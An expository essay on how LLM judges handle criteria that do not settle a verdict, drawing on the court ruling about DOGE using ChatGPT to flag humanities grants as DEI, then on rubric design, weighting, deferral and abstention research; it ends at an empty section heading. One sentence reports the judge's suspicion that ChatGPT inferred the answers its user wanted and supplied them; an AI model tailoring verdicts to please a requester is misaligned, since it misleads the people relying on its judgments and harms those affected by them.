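# How an AI model should judge by a criterion it cannot make precise

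## What it means for a criterion not to settle the verdict

A large language model (LLM) can score an essay, rank job applicants or sort documents into classes. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The person who sets the task gives the model a criterion to judge by, such as "helpful", "qualified" or "hate speech". The criterion is often a single word or phrase that clearly fits some cases and leaves others open. The model usually gives a verdict on the open cases too, in the same form and tone as on the clear ones.

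### The humanities grants

Judge McMahon's May 2026 ruling on lawsuits over cancelled humanities grants, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, documents one such task in unusual detail, showing how officials chose the grants. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, museums and archives. Executive orders of January 2025 had told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH employees rated four years of awards by their connection to DEI and related themes, as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created that year, then took over.

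One of the two, Justin Fox, was looking for more grants to cancel among those marked not applicable. He submitted the short descriptions in NEH's spreadsheet to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to stay under 120 characters and begin with "Yes." or "No." ACLS (2026), a federation of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs, gives the number of descriptions as 1,162 in its online exhibit list and quotes another line of the prompt, which forbade the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". So Fox gave instructions on the answer's length, first word and style, but didn't explain what DEI meant.

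He testified that he had not defined the term and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. His colleague Nate Cavanaugh testified that they had not looked at the applications or the projects' websites. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, whose name went on the termination letters, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When lawyers showed him some of its one-line rationales, he agreed that the rationales identified nothing related to DEI.

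McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE labelled as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH employees' ratings, so this figure is not the number of times ChatGPT answered "Yes". A "No" did not give a grant much protection either, since several hundred grants without the label were cancelled because the previous administration had awarded them.

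Some of ChatGPT's answers were strange. It answered yes for a whaling museum's plan for an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, and a history of how the plastics industry pushed cities to rewrite their building codes. It also answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but no for a Texas programme in which veterans would read war literature, explaining that it "focuses on veterans". McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred which answers Fox wanted and gave them. Nobody tested that, and the wording of the question may explain much of the pattern, since one word like "inclusive" is arguably enough for a project to "relate at all". But no single reading of the question fits all the answers. A reading loose enough to include the plastics history would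 probably include the Texas programme too. Because the term was undefined, the standard seems to have changed from one description to the next.

The plastics verdict is a mistake. A history of building codes has nothing to do with DEI on any sensible reading of the term, so "no" was a supported verdict, meaning one that follows from the stated criterion under every reading or weighting the criterion allows. A documentary about the Colfax massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, is harder. The Merriam-Webster dictionary, which McMahon cites, defines DEI as a set of values and related policies for treating the members of a group inclusively, and a historical film is not such a policy. McMahon treats DEI as the viewpoint that the exclusion of historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, which a film might or might not express. Fox treated DEI as a subject, and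 testified that the film counted because "It's focused on a singular race." McDonald disagreed with him. Such a case is underdetermined, meaning that the stated criterion is compatible with more than one verdict. ChatGPT could not have worked out which official to side with by reading the word "DEI" more carefully.

Greater precision alone would not have fixed the exercise. Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched the descriptions for a list of keywords, including "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot". A keyword search settles every case, because the word is either there or not, but it lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named for. DEI also may not have been the quality the two men were looking for. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that they had made clear they wanted to end any grant that did not fit the new administration's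 priorities.

None of this decided the lawsuit. McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds:

- The terminations punished grantees for a perceived viewpoint, and for their association with the previous administration, in breach of the First Amendment.
- They sorted grants by race, religion, sex and similar traits, in breach of the equal-protection guarantee in the Fifth Amendment.
- DOGE had no statutory authority to end NEH grants at all.

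The government had argued that a court would need to examine whether the DEI label was right for each grant. McMahon replied that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label alone had marked a grant for termination. Even if officials had defined DEI perfectly and applied the definition without error, terminating grants on that basis would still have been viewpoint discrimination, and they would still have lacked the authority to do it. The plaintiffs had also called the mass cancellation arbitrary and capricious because the grants were not reviewed individually. McMahon did not decide that claim, which comes closest to a complaint about the method. She declared the terminations void and ordered the government to rescind the notices, but did not order it to pay any money immediately.

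One part of the ruling does apply to LLM judges in general. Government lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint-based sorting. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications the government's own.

### Where LLM judges work

The NEH episode is an extreme case of a common practice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) collects other examples. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT, rather than having people review each book, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". Platforms use LLMs to label posts as hate speech or incitement, and hiring managers may use them to rank candidates by how qualified they are. Teachers use them to grade essays, where the criterion may be a page of detailed descriptions for each mark or just "better".

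To evaluate a new model, AI developers have a judge model read two answers to the same question and pick the more helpful one, many thousands of times, because human raters are slow and expensive. In training, the new model learns from the judge's preferences, so whatever the judge took "helpful" to mean ends up in the new model's behaviour. Some developers write down the principles for this kind of training in a document often called a constitution. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that such documents rely on words like "biased" and "legitimate", which also need interpreting.

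Evaluation and moderation systems are mostly built around labels that can be counted, so they often force a choice of one label, with no way to express doubt or to say that several labels are reasonable. This is convenient and does no harm in clear cases, but in open cases it hides that they were open. The consequences vary a lot. An odd reading of "helpful" may move a model a place or two in a ranking, whereas an odd reading of "qualified" denies a particular person a job. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see harm in letting machines settle contested terms at all, and they also stress scale, because a reviewer with peculiar ideas affects one pile of files, while a model brings the same tendency to everyone who asks.

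### Why a criterion can leave a case open

Suppose a moderator has to decide whether a post is "harmful", and the post truthfully reports that a local restaurant owner has a conviction for fraud. The post may ruin his reputation, but it puts nobody in physical danger. The criterion is ambiguous because "harmful" has several distinct meanings and the request does not say which one applies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this word as an example, since the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. Studying the post more closely will not resolve the ambiguity, but the platform could resolve it in one line if it has a meaning in mind. Sometimes it has none, because the people who drafted the rule agreed on the word without agreeing on what it meant.

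A vague term has one meaning but no clear boundary. "Tall" is vague because no particular height marks the point where tallness starts. Similarly, an employer who asks for "recent graduates" means people who finished their studies not long ago, but that doesn't settle whether someone who finished three years ago counts, even if the judge knows the exact graduation date. Asking the employer may help, but in a different way from asking the platform about "harmful", because the employer probably has no cut-off in mind and will have to choose one to answer.

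A term can be both ambiguous and vague. Once the platform has settled on emotional harm, it still has to say how much upset is enough. For this reason Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly treat the two together, calling both "ambiguity", which suits their purpose of listing the risks of machine interpretation. A judge that has to work out what to ask needs to distinguish them, because it should ask "which?" when a term is ambiguous and "how much?" when it is vague.

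A criterion can fail to settle a verdict even when its terms are clear enough, because the weight of each term is unspecified. Suppose an employer wants the "most qualified" applicant and says that experience and writing both count. On a ten-point scale, Ortiz scores 9 for experience and 5 for writing, Brandt scores 6 and 7, and Hale scores 5 and 4. If experience has weight *w* and writing has weight 1 − *w*, Ortiz's total is 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) and Brandt's is 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*). Ortiz comes out ahead when *w* is above 0.4, and Brandt when it is below. The employer never specified *w*, so the choice between them is underdetermined. Hale scores lower than both on both counts and so loses at every weight, which means the criterion supports ruling out Hale even though it doesn't support choosing Ortiz. Better evidence about the applicants might settle the choice by showing that Ortiz writes as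 well as Brandt. Otherwise, only the employer can supply the weight, and many employers have never thought about it.

A criterion can be precise and still not settle the verdict because evidence is missing. "Holds a current nursing licence" has only one meaning and hardly any borderline cases, but a CV that doesn't mention a licence leaves the question open. Looking the applicant up in the register settles it. The judge only has to notice the omission and not conclude from it that the applicant has no licence.

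The hardest standard to put into a prompt is one that the requester can recognize but not describe. A magazine editor can consistently tell within a page whether a story suits the magazine, but she cannot write down what she looks for. If a colleague presses her for rules, she will offer a few, such as "a strong voice", and then turn down the next story that has one. Her standard is real, but more questions may not bring it out. Forty stories marked with her yes or no would give a judge something to imitate, but they would convey only part of the standard, because many different rules fit those forty decisions and give different verdicts on the next story.

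Real requests mix these problems. In Fox's question, "DEI" was ambiguous, "relate at all" was vague, and the spreadsheet descriptions left out most of the evidence. The applications, which nobody opened, would have supplied that evidence, but they would not have helped decide whether a film about a massacre counts as DEI.

### What a judge can do about it

The room a judge has to decide where the stated criterion does not is called discretion. An LLM judge has it whether or not anyone meant to grant it, and it can do at least four things with it:

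- It can operationalize the criterion, that is, turn it into checks that show case by case whether it is met. The result is a rubric, a written list of checks or graded levels, with or without a rule for combining them.
- It can withhold the verdict for now, in order to ask the requester a question or pass the case to someone else. This is deferral.
- It can decide the case on a declared premise, an added assumption, stated openly, that turns an underdetermined case into a decided one.
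- It can decline to give any verdict on that criterion, which is refusal.

A fifth course, and the common default, is a bare verdict. The model picks a reading or a weighting, applies it, and reports only the result. In an underdetermined case this amounts to silent value completion, a definite verdict without the premise that decided it. Researchers have begun to measure how often models do this. Fox's prompt encouraged bare verdicts with its compulsory first word and 120-character limit, but it left room to state the deciding premise. For the Colfax film, "Yes. But only if any project on a minority's history counts as DEI" has the required opening and uses little more than half of the limit.

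## The case for writing an explicit rubric

Someone who has to apply a criterion like "relates to DEI" to a thousand cases can first write down what would count. Universities argued about doing this long before AI developers did. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes a steady move since the mid-1990s from grading essays by overall impression to grading them against a list of criteria. Sadler criticizes the move but gives a fair account of the reasons for it. Students who know the criteria in advance can write towards them, graders apply the same template to every essay, and a student with a poor grade can see why.

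These reasons carry over to LLM judges. Repeatability may matter even more for them, because a model starts afresh with every request and can read a term like "DEI" differently each time. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic's guide to testing AI systems, warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. Whether rubrics also make verdicts more accurate has to be tested by experiment.

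People can also find and fix mistakes in a written rule, whereas a grader that returns only an overall impression gives them no rule to examine. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher found several faults in the grading, including a rule that penalized "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the grading fixed and a less restrictive setup for the model, the score rose to 95%.

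The best argument for writing a rubric for a vague criterion is that it shows the requester what the model has assumed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with LLMs set up automatic checks on a model's output. The model's task was to extract named entities, such as companies, from tweets, and all nine people wanted no hashtags in the result. One meant that "#Nike" should yield nothing, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. GPT-4 turned both requests into the same check, a search for the character "#", which suited the second person but not the first. This difference became clear only once there was a concrete check to disagree with.

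Requesters seldom notice such gaps on their own. Microsoft's (2026) advice to teams that test coding models gives the example "Uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a kit for building on a company's software). The phrase seems complete to anyone who knows what correct use looks like, but the judge model may not know.

### Building a rubric

Suppose someone at NEH had asked a model for a rubric instead of a thousand one-line answers. The model would have begun by proposing readings of "relates to DEI". The court case contains three: the dictionary's (a policy or programme for including some group), McMahon's (the view that excluding disadvantaged groups is wrong), and Fox's (having such a group as the subject). The exercise might have stopped there, because Fox's reading, written out, is something like "Is the project about people of a particular race?", and an agency lawyer would be very unlikely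 to approve that question.

Each reading then becomes a check that a judge can answer from the description, which helps separate mistakes from disputes. The plastics history fails all three checks, so a "yes" is a mistake. The Colfax film fails the first and passes the third, and a short description probably doesn't settle the second. A "yes" for the film is open to dispute because it depends on whether the third check should count.

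*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for LLMs, says that checks should be independent of one another and that different judges should be able to reproduce the answers. Independence is hard to achieve. Sadler reports that criteria that look distinct on paper tend to become hard to tell apart once grading starts, and this could easily happen to the second and third checks on the film.

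Scoring each check separately helps a little with this. When a judge reads the whole rubric at once, a strong impression on one point can colour the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. To reduce this, the open-source software presented in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sends each check to the model as its own request. The model replies that the case meets the check, that it doesn't, or that it cannot tell, and gives a short reason. Rao and Callison-Burch's later paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), notes that this multiplies the number of requests by the number of checks but raises the cost by much less.

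Someone has to decide how to score a check when the answer is "cannot tell". Suppose an applicant passes two of three equally weighted checks. The third is whether they have a nursing licence, and their CV doesn't mention one. The applicant scores 2 out of 2 if the software skips that check, and 2 out of 3 if it counts the check as zero. *Autorubric* offers both options, and the criterion itself gives no reason to choose one over the other.

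The usual way to combine the answers is a weighted sum. Let *v*ₖ be 1 if the case passes check *k* and 0 if it fails, and let the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. The score is the sum of *w*ₖ*v*ₖ over all the checks. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric judges typically give all *K* checks the same weight, 1/*K*. The weight of each part of the criterion then depends on how many checks the author happens to split it into.

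Ortiz and Brandt, the two applicants from the earlier example, show how much this can matter. Ortiz scored 9 for experience and 5 for writing, and Brandt scored 6 and 7. If the rubric has one line for each quality, Ortiz wins with an average of 7 to Brandt's 6.5. Suppose the model splits writing into grammar, structure and tone, and both applicants get their old writing score on all three. Experience then counts for only a quarter of the total, and Brandt wins by 6.75 to 6, although nobody decided that writing matters three times as much as experience.

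Anthropic also mentions combining checks by requiring a case to pass all of them, or by mixing that rule with a weighted total. One judge prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) lists the dimensions and instructs the model to use its judgement in weighing the ones that matter for the case. This is flexible, but the requester learns no more about the weighting than from a bare verdict.

The draft then needs a trial on borderline cases. Anthropic's standard for a good test item is that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on it. The whaling museum's "inclusive" exhibition would probably fail that standard, because the word may describe a programme for an excluded group or just a room that suits visitors of all ages, and the first check leaves unclear whether the room counts. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) automates a similar test. Several models answer each candidate check on a set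 of cases, and the method keeps only the checks on which they agree often enough. However, judges can agree perfectly on a useless check, such as "Does the description contain the word 'tribal'?", which would easily pass this filter.

Sadler proposes a more demanding test, in which the person who wrote the rubric looks for clearly outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, and for work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good overall. Finding either shows that something is missing from the criteria or from the rule for combining them. The test only works if somebody can recognize outstanding work without the rubric, which Sadler believes experienced teachers can do.

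### Yes/no checks, graded levels and calibrated scores

Yes/no checks suit features that are either present or absent. A vague feature needs a cut-off first. "Recent graduate" might become "finished within the last two years", which makes the answers consistent but draws an arbitrary line. A graded rubric instead describes several levels, typically from 1 to 5, and as *RubriX* (2026) explains, the judge returns the level whose description fits best. This preserves more information. In an example from Anthropic, a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately, yet the single check "Did the customer get the refund?" would give both of them zero. But a five-level scale has four boundaries that can be vague.

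Models and people agree more often on yes/no checks than on graded ones. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, agreement between human annotators and judge models was 0.72 to 0.76 on yes/no checks, where 1 is perfect, and 0.53 to 0.57 when a middle grade was available. Part of that drop occurs because a third label creates more ways to disagree. Disagreements on graded scales also tend to be small. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge model on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference grade exactly 38–58% of the time on the four graded criteria, but came within one level 85–93% of the time. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared graded scales and found that people and models matched most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 in most cases.

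Both formats have problems when someone wants to compare scores across questions. A model can rank the search results for one query finely, but the best result for an obscure query may be less useful than the tenth for an easy one. Absolute grades allow the comparison but leave many results tied. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of judgement.

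A judge model first compares the results for each query in batches of ten, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a score θ for each result. The judge then answers five yes/no questions about every result, the same five for all queries and each harder to pass than the one before:

1. Is the topic clearly related to the query?
2. Does the document contain specific, useful information?
3. Does it discuss the particular thing that the query names?
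4. Does it answer the main question directly?
5. Does it treat the topic in depth?

Item response theory connects the two stages. Test designers use it to put exam-takers on one scale by their answers to shared questions. Here the documents are the exam-takers and the checks are the questions. The probability that document *i* passes check *c* for query *j* is σ(γ_c(τ_jθ_i + α_j − β_c)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. For each query, τ_j stretches and α_j shifts the document scores θ_i so that they predict the answers to the five checks. The difficulty β_c is the adjusted score at which a document has an even chance of passing the check, and γ_c measures how sharply the check separates better documents from worse ones. On one collection of queries, the estimated difficulty rose from −2.57 for the first check to 4.12 for the last.

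Schmidt and colleagues had 46 people grade documents without seeing any scores, and calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. They also tried fifteen variants of the rubric. Their clear conclusions about which search system was better reversed only when a rubric ignored the query or had only very easy or only very hard checks. A term like "qualified", whose readings differ more, would be a harder test.

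However, calibration never changes the order of two documents for the same query, because τ_j is always positive. That order comes entirely from the model's overall comparison in the first stage, so the calibrated scores can't explain it. Applied to hiring, the method could show that one job attracted a stronger field than another, but the checks could not explain why Ortiz ranked above Brandt.

### When a finished rubric still does not decide

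Even with clear checks and accurate scores, a rubric can leave the winner undecided if nobody has said how the checks trade off against each other, as with Ortiz and Brandt. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this. If *x* is the vector of differences between two candidates' scores on each check (A minus B), and *W* is the set of weightings the rubric allows, then *w·x* is A's lead over B under any weighting *w* in *W*. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if the minimum of *w·x* over *W* is above zero, and a verdict for B only if the maximum is below zero. Otherwise, it doesn't support a winner.

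Their example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four yes/no checks.

| Check | A | B | A − B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers two ways to travel | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about the price | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
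| Settles on a single recommendation | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Total for B** | | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the rubric allows both weightings and everything between them, A's lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither verdict. Equal weights produce an exact tie, so they don't settle it either.

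The requester can settle the matter without supplying exact weights. If she says that each of the first two checks should carry at least 0.30, they carry at least 0.60 together and the other two carry at most 0.40, so A leads by at least 0.20 under every weighting she allows. Similarly, an employer who says that experience counts for at least half has settled the choice in favour of Ortiz over Brandt.

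The calculation takes little compute. Because *w·x* is linear in the weights, a program only has to evaluate it at the extreme weightings, which doesn't require a language model. Pan and colleagues recommend that models score the checks and that a program of this kind then work out which verdicts the scores support. If a rubric allows a weight of zero, a candidate who is better on one check and equal on the rest has no supported win, because that check might count for nothing. Giving every check a small minimum weight fixes this.

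People who can't state their weights may reveal them through their choices. Pan and colleagues used data from 80 people who compared pairs of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. For each person, they took up to four early choices in which the three qualities conflicted and worked out which weightings fit those choices. No weighting fit the choices of two people. The others' choices narrowed the weightings enough to settle 110 more comparisons out of 4,847. The person had a clear preference in 106 of those 110, and the weightings contradicted it in 16.

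The weights are easier to recover when the judges scored by adding up points. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the weights from teaching assistants' marks on a chemistry exam. For three of the four questions, the estimates were close to whole numbers and reproduced the marks almost perfectly.

The test assumes a weighted sum is the right kind of rule, and sometimes it isn't. Sadler points out that an essay that barely addresses the assigned task should not recover the lost marks through good presentation. A weighted sum always lets one quality make up for another to some extent, so the rubric needs a separate rule for such cases, such as failing an off-topic essay whatever its other scores. Pan and colleagues also say that vetoes and strict priorities need their own rules.

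### Criteria that emerge during grading

The main objection to writing an explicit rubric is that people discover their criteria by grading. Five of the nine practitioners in the hashtag study wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading some outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging the outputs.

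Nine people working on one task are weak evidence for so general a claim, and their criteria might have settled after another hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would have, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among both domain experts and lay users, but raises the question of how much is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the outputs people happened to see. The two practitioners may have learned that a few common nouns do no harm, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The second possibility is worrying in hiring, where a manager who has just met a likeable applicant may convince themselves that experience was never that important.

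Sadler's more fundamental objection is that any preset list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Published rubrics for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, and he refers to a collection of more than 50. Eventually a teacher will read an essay whose decisive strength is not on the list. Having promised to use only the listed criteria, the teacher must, strictly speaking, ignore that strength. In practice, Sadler says, many teachers adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves. If so, the written scores no longer explain the grade, and the rubric loses the transparency that was supposed to justify it. LLM judges may have a similar problem, since Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the reasons a model gives for its scores are after-the-fact rationalizations.

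Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with other academics, and he doesn't count how often any of this happens. He also admits that grading by overall impression has well-documented faults. Teachers become more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile, and an excellent essay can lower the grade of the mediocre one that follows it.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that a rubric doesn't have to be final. Shankar and colleagues themselves suggest refining the criteria while grading, much as instructors update a marking guide when they see common errors and then regrade the earlier work. An employer could try a draft on last year's applications, correct the checks that gave strange results, rescore all the old applications, and settle on a version before opening this year's. If an applicant has a decisive strength that the rubric doesn't cover, the judge can report it separately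 and leave the rubric scores unchanged. The manager who changes his mind about experience can still revise the rubric, but he has to accept the result for every applicant.

This reply works best when the requester is the only person who relies on the criteria. A developer can revise the rubric it uses to test its own model as often as it likes, but a university that announced its criteria in September can't fairly change them in December, even to improve them.

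Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, complain that several critics rely on anecdotes and personal experience. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, which summarizes their review, adds that the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to give feedback on unfinished work. This is more reassuring for developers who use rubrics to find a model's weaknesses or to reward it in training than for people applying for grants and jobs, who usually receive a final verdict.

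Revising the rubric further may not help the magazine editor who knows a suitable story when she reads one. Sadler thinks that some criteria cannot be put into words, even in principle, and that people learn them only through experience. If hers are like this, a rubric might still screen out stories in the wrong genre or at twice the permitted length, but she would have to read the rest herself.

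## The case for asking or passing the decision to a person

Like the magazine editor, people with more ordinary criteria often know something the judge doesn't. An employer who wants the "most qualified" applicant may know that the last person in the job wrote reports nobody could follow, which a model couldn't learn from the CVs. Even an employer with no such fact in mind is the one who gets to say what "qualified" means for the job.

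Dave Willner's talk *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024) gives an example of what happens when nobody asks. Willner helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed particular things to remove, then told moderators to remove anything else that was sexually explicit. The moderators immediately started taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands. The rule could be read that way, but its writers meant something else. The moderators could not have learned this by rereading the rule, but the writers could have explained it in a sentence.

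Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that when a court or legislature settles the meaning of a contested word, people know who did it, can demand reasons and can object. When a model settles it, the power to decide moves to the companies that build and deploy the model. If the model asks a person instead, the choice stays with someone who has to answer for it.

The person to ask isn't always the one typing the prompt. For the Colfax film, that was probably McDonald, whose name was on the termination letters, not Fox. McDonald's answer would have settled what the term meant, though DOGE would still have had no authority to end the grants.

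### Three ways to defer

A judge can ask a clarifying question before it judges anything. For the humanities grants, the question might have been "Does a history of a minority count as DEI, or only a programme that promotes inclusion?" The answer would have settled the Colfax film and every similar grant in the spreadsheet. Reading a sample of the cases first helps the model choose what to ask, because most terms are ambiguous in some way and only the cases show which ambiguities matter.

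Nobody can anticipate every case in one question, so a judge may also pass individual cases to a person. Content moderation already works this way. In *CoPE*, a paper on a small moderation model, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain that platforms largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion. Reviewers instead follow exacting rules, which often include when to send a post up for closer review.

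A model needs some signal for when to escalate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one that they credit to Willner, in which the model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the post as borderline and sends it to the policy writers. For example, if one paraphrase of the Facebook rule bans "sexual activity" and another bans "pornographic" images, a photo of a couple kissing might break one version but not the other, while a photo of a bridge would pass both. The policy writers can then decide about the kissing photo and correct the wording so that they don't have to review every similar photo.

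This method can miss cases and raise false alarms. If the model thinks every paraphrase covers kissing, its verdicts agree and nobody hears about the problem. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which models gave inconsistent moderation verdicts after minor changes to a prompt's wording, so a disagreement between paraphrases may come from the model rather than the policy. Each such false alarm takes the policy's writers a few minutes to check.

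The judge can also return every verdict it considers defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of asking for a rating. A forced choice allows only one option, while a "response set" contains every option the rater finds reasonable. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable may therefore answer "yes" when forced to choose. This affected which judge looked best when the researchers tested five commercial LLMs on rating toxicity. The model they would have chosen using the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

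For the three job applicants, the set would contain Ortiz and Brandt but not Hale, which saves the employer some work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest showing the possible readings side by side, with a short reason for each and a note of where they differ. A control could let the user switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives".

The requester needs to know what a set of verdicts means, though. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), a judge model returns both answers when it can't determine which one people prefer, and the case goes to a human. For Guerdan and colleagues, returning both means that either verdict is reasonable. A stronger model may be able to determine which answer people prefer, but it can't settle a case where both verdicts are reasonable because the criterion lacks a definition.

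### When deferring is worth it

Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs *c*, deferring costs *d*, and the judge's best verdict has probability *p* of being right. Giving that verdict is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, and deferring is worth −*d*. The judge should therefore answer when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > −*d*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 4 and *d* = 0.5, the threshold is 3.5/5 = 0.7. Raising *c*, the penalty for a wrong verdict, to 9 raises the threshold to 0.85. On a yes/no question, the judge's best guess has at least an even chance of being right, so deferring is never better than answering once the threshold is 0.5 or lower. With *c* = 4, the threshold falls to 0.5 when *d* reaches 1.5.

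The person who receives a deferred case usually gives a verdict, so *d* has to account for the value of that verdict as well as the wait. If that person is right with probability *q* and the burden of consulting them is *k*, deferring is worth *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) − *k*, and the condition for answering becomes *p* > *q* − *k*/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 4, *q* = 0.95 and *k* = 1.25, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.7 again. If one question to the same person settles 25 cases, the burden per case drops to 0.05 and the threshold rises to 0.94. A question that covers many cases can therefore be worth asking even if the judge is fairly confident about each one.

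All this assumes that one verdict is right. That is true when the criterion supports the same verdict under every weighting it allows, and the judge can then go wrong only by misreading the evidence. But the employer's criterion doesn't make either Ortiz or Brandt the right choice. In an underdetermined case like this, *p* can only be the probability that the employer, a typical recruiter or a majority of recruiters would agree with the verdict, and its value depends on which of these is meant.

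Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a guarantee of this kind. Their judge models compare two texts, and the guarantee concerns agreement with the majority of human annotators. It works in three steps:

1. The model imitates several annotators, usually five, after seeing a few example preferences for each. Its confidence is low if the imitated annotators disagree.
2. The system compares the model's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set, typically 500 cases. It starts with a very strict confidence threshold and relaxes it for as long as a statistical upper bound on the rate of disagreement stays below the limit the user chose.
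3. If a small model isn't confident enough about a new case, the case goes to a stronger model. If the strongest isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

When GPT-4 judged every pair of answers from real chatbot conversations, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system reached the target in 91% of 1,000 trials, but it judged only 63% of the pairs. Only one person labeled each pair, so these figures measure agreement with that person's judgment.

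The system does seem to abstain on more contested cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five fresh labels per pair and found that, on average, 90% of people agreed with the majority on pairs the system judged, compared with 82% on pairs it declined. But if 60% of recruiters would pick Ortiz, a judge could be almost certain that the majority prefers Ortiz, and so pass any confidence threshold, even though the employer may agree with the 40% who would pick Brandt.

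Later guarantees have the same limitation. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) caps the error rate among the verdicts a judge model gives. The model sees each pair of answers in both orders and the results are averaged, so a tendency to favour the first answer counts as uncertainty. For an error limit of 10%, the calibration rule requires at least 10 accepted verdicts for every error, plus 10 more, so 20 errors need 210. At that limit, the judges answered 43–58% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and 25–54% from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. With a 5% limit on MT-Bench, the smallest judge answered 2% and the largest 7%. These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and current models would probably answer more. The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases resemble the later ones, and Badshah and colleagues removed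 every pair that people had called a tie.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to lists of up to 20 candidates. Confidence is a poor guide on such long lists because the model spreads its probability over so many options. The system first draws up a shortlist, then picks one candidate from it or abstains. If the shortlist contains the humans' favourite at least 90% of the time, and the pick from such a shortlist is right at least 90% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The proof assumes that every list has exactly one candidate that humans prefer, which is in doubt with Ortiz and Brandt.

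A confidence threshold is useful once the judge has checked that the criterion supports a verdict. If the criterion doesn't support one, high confidence doesn't justify deciding without asking the employer.

### What deferral costs in coverage

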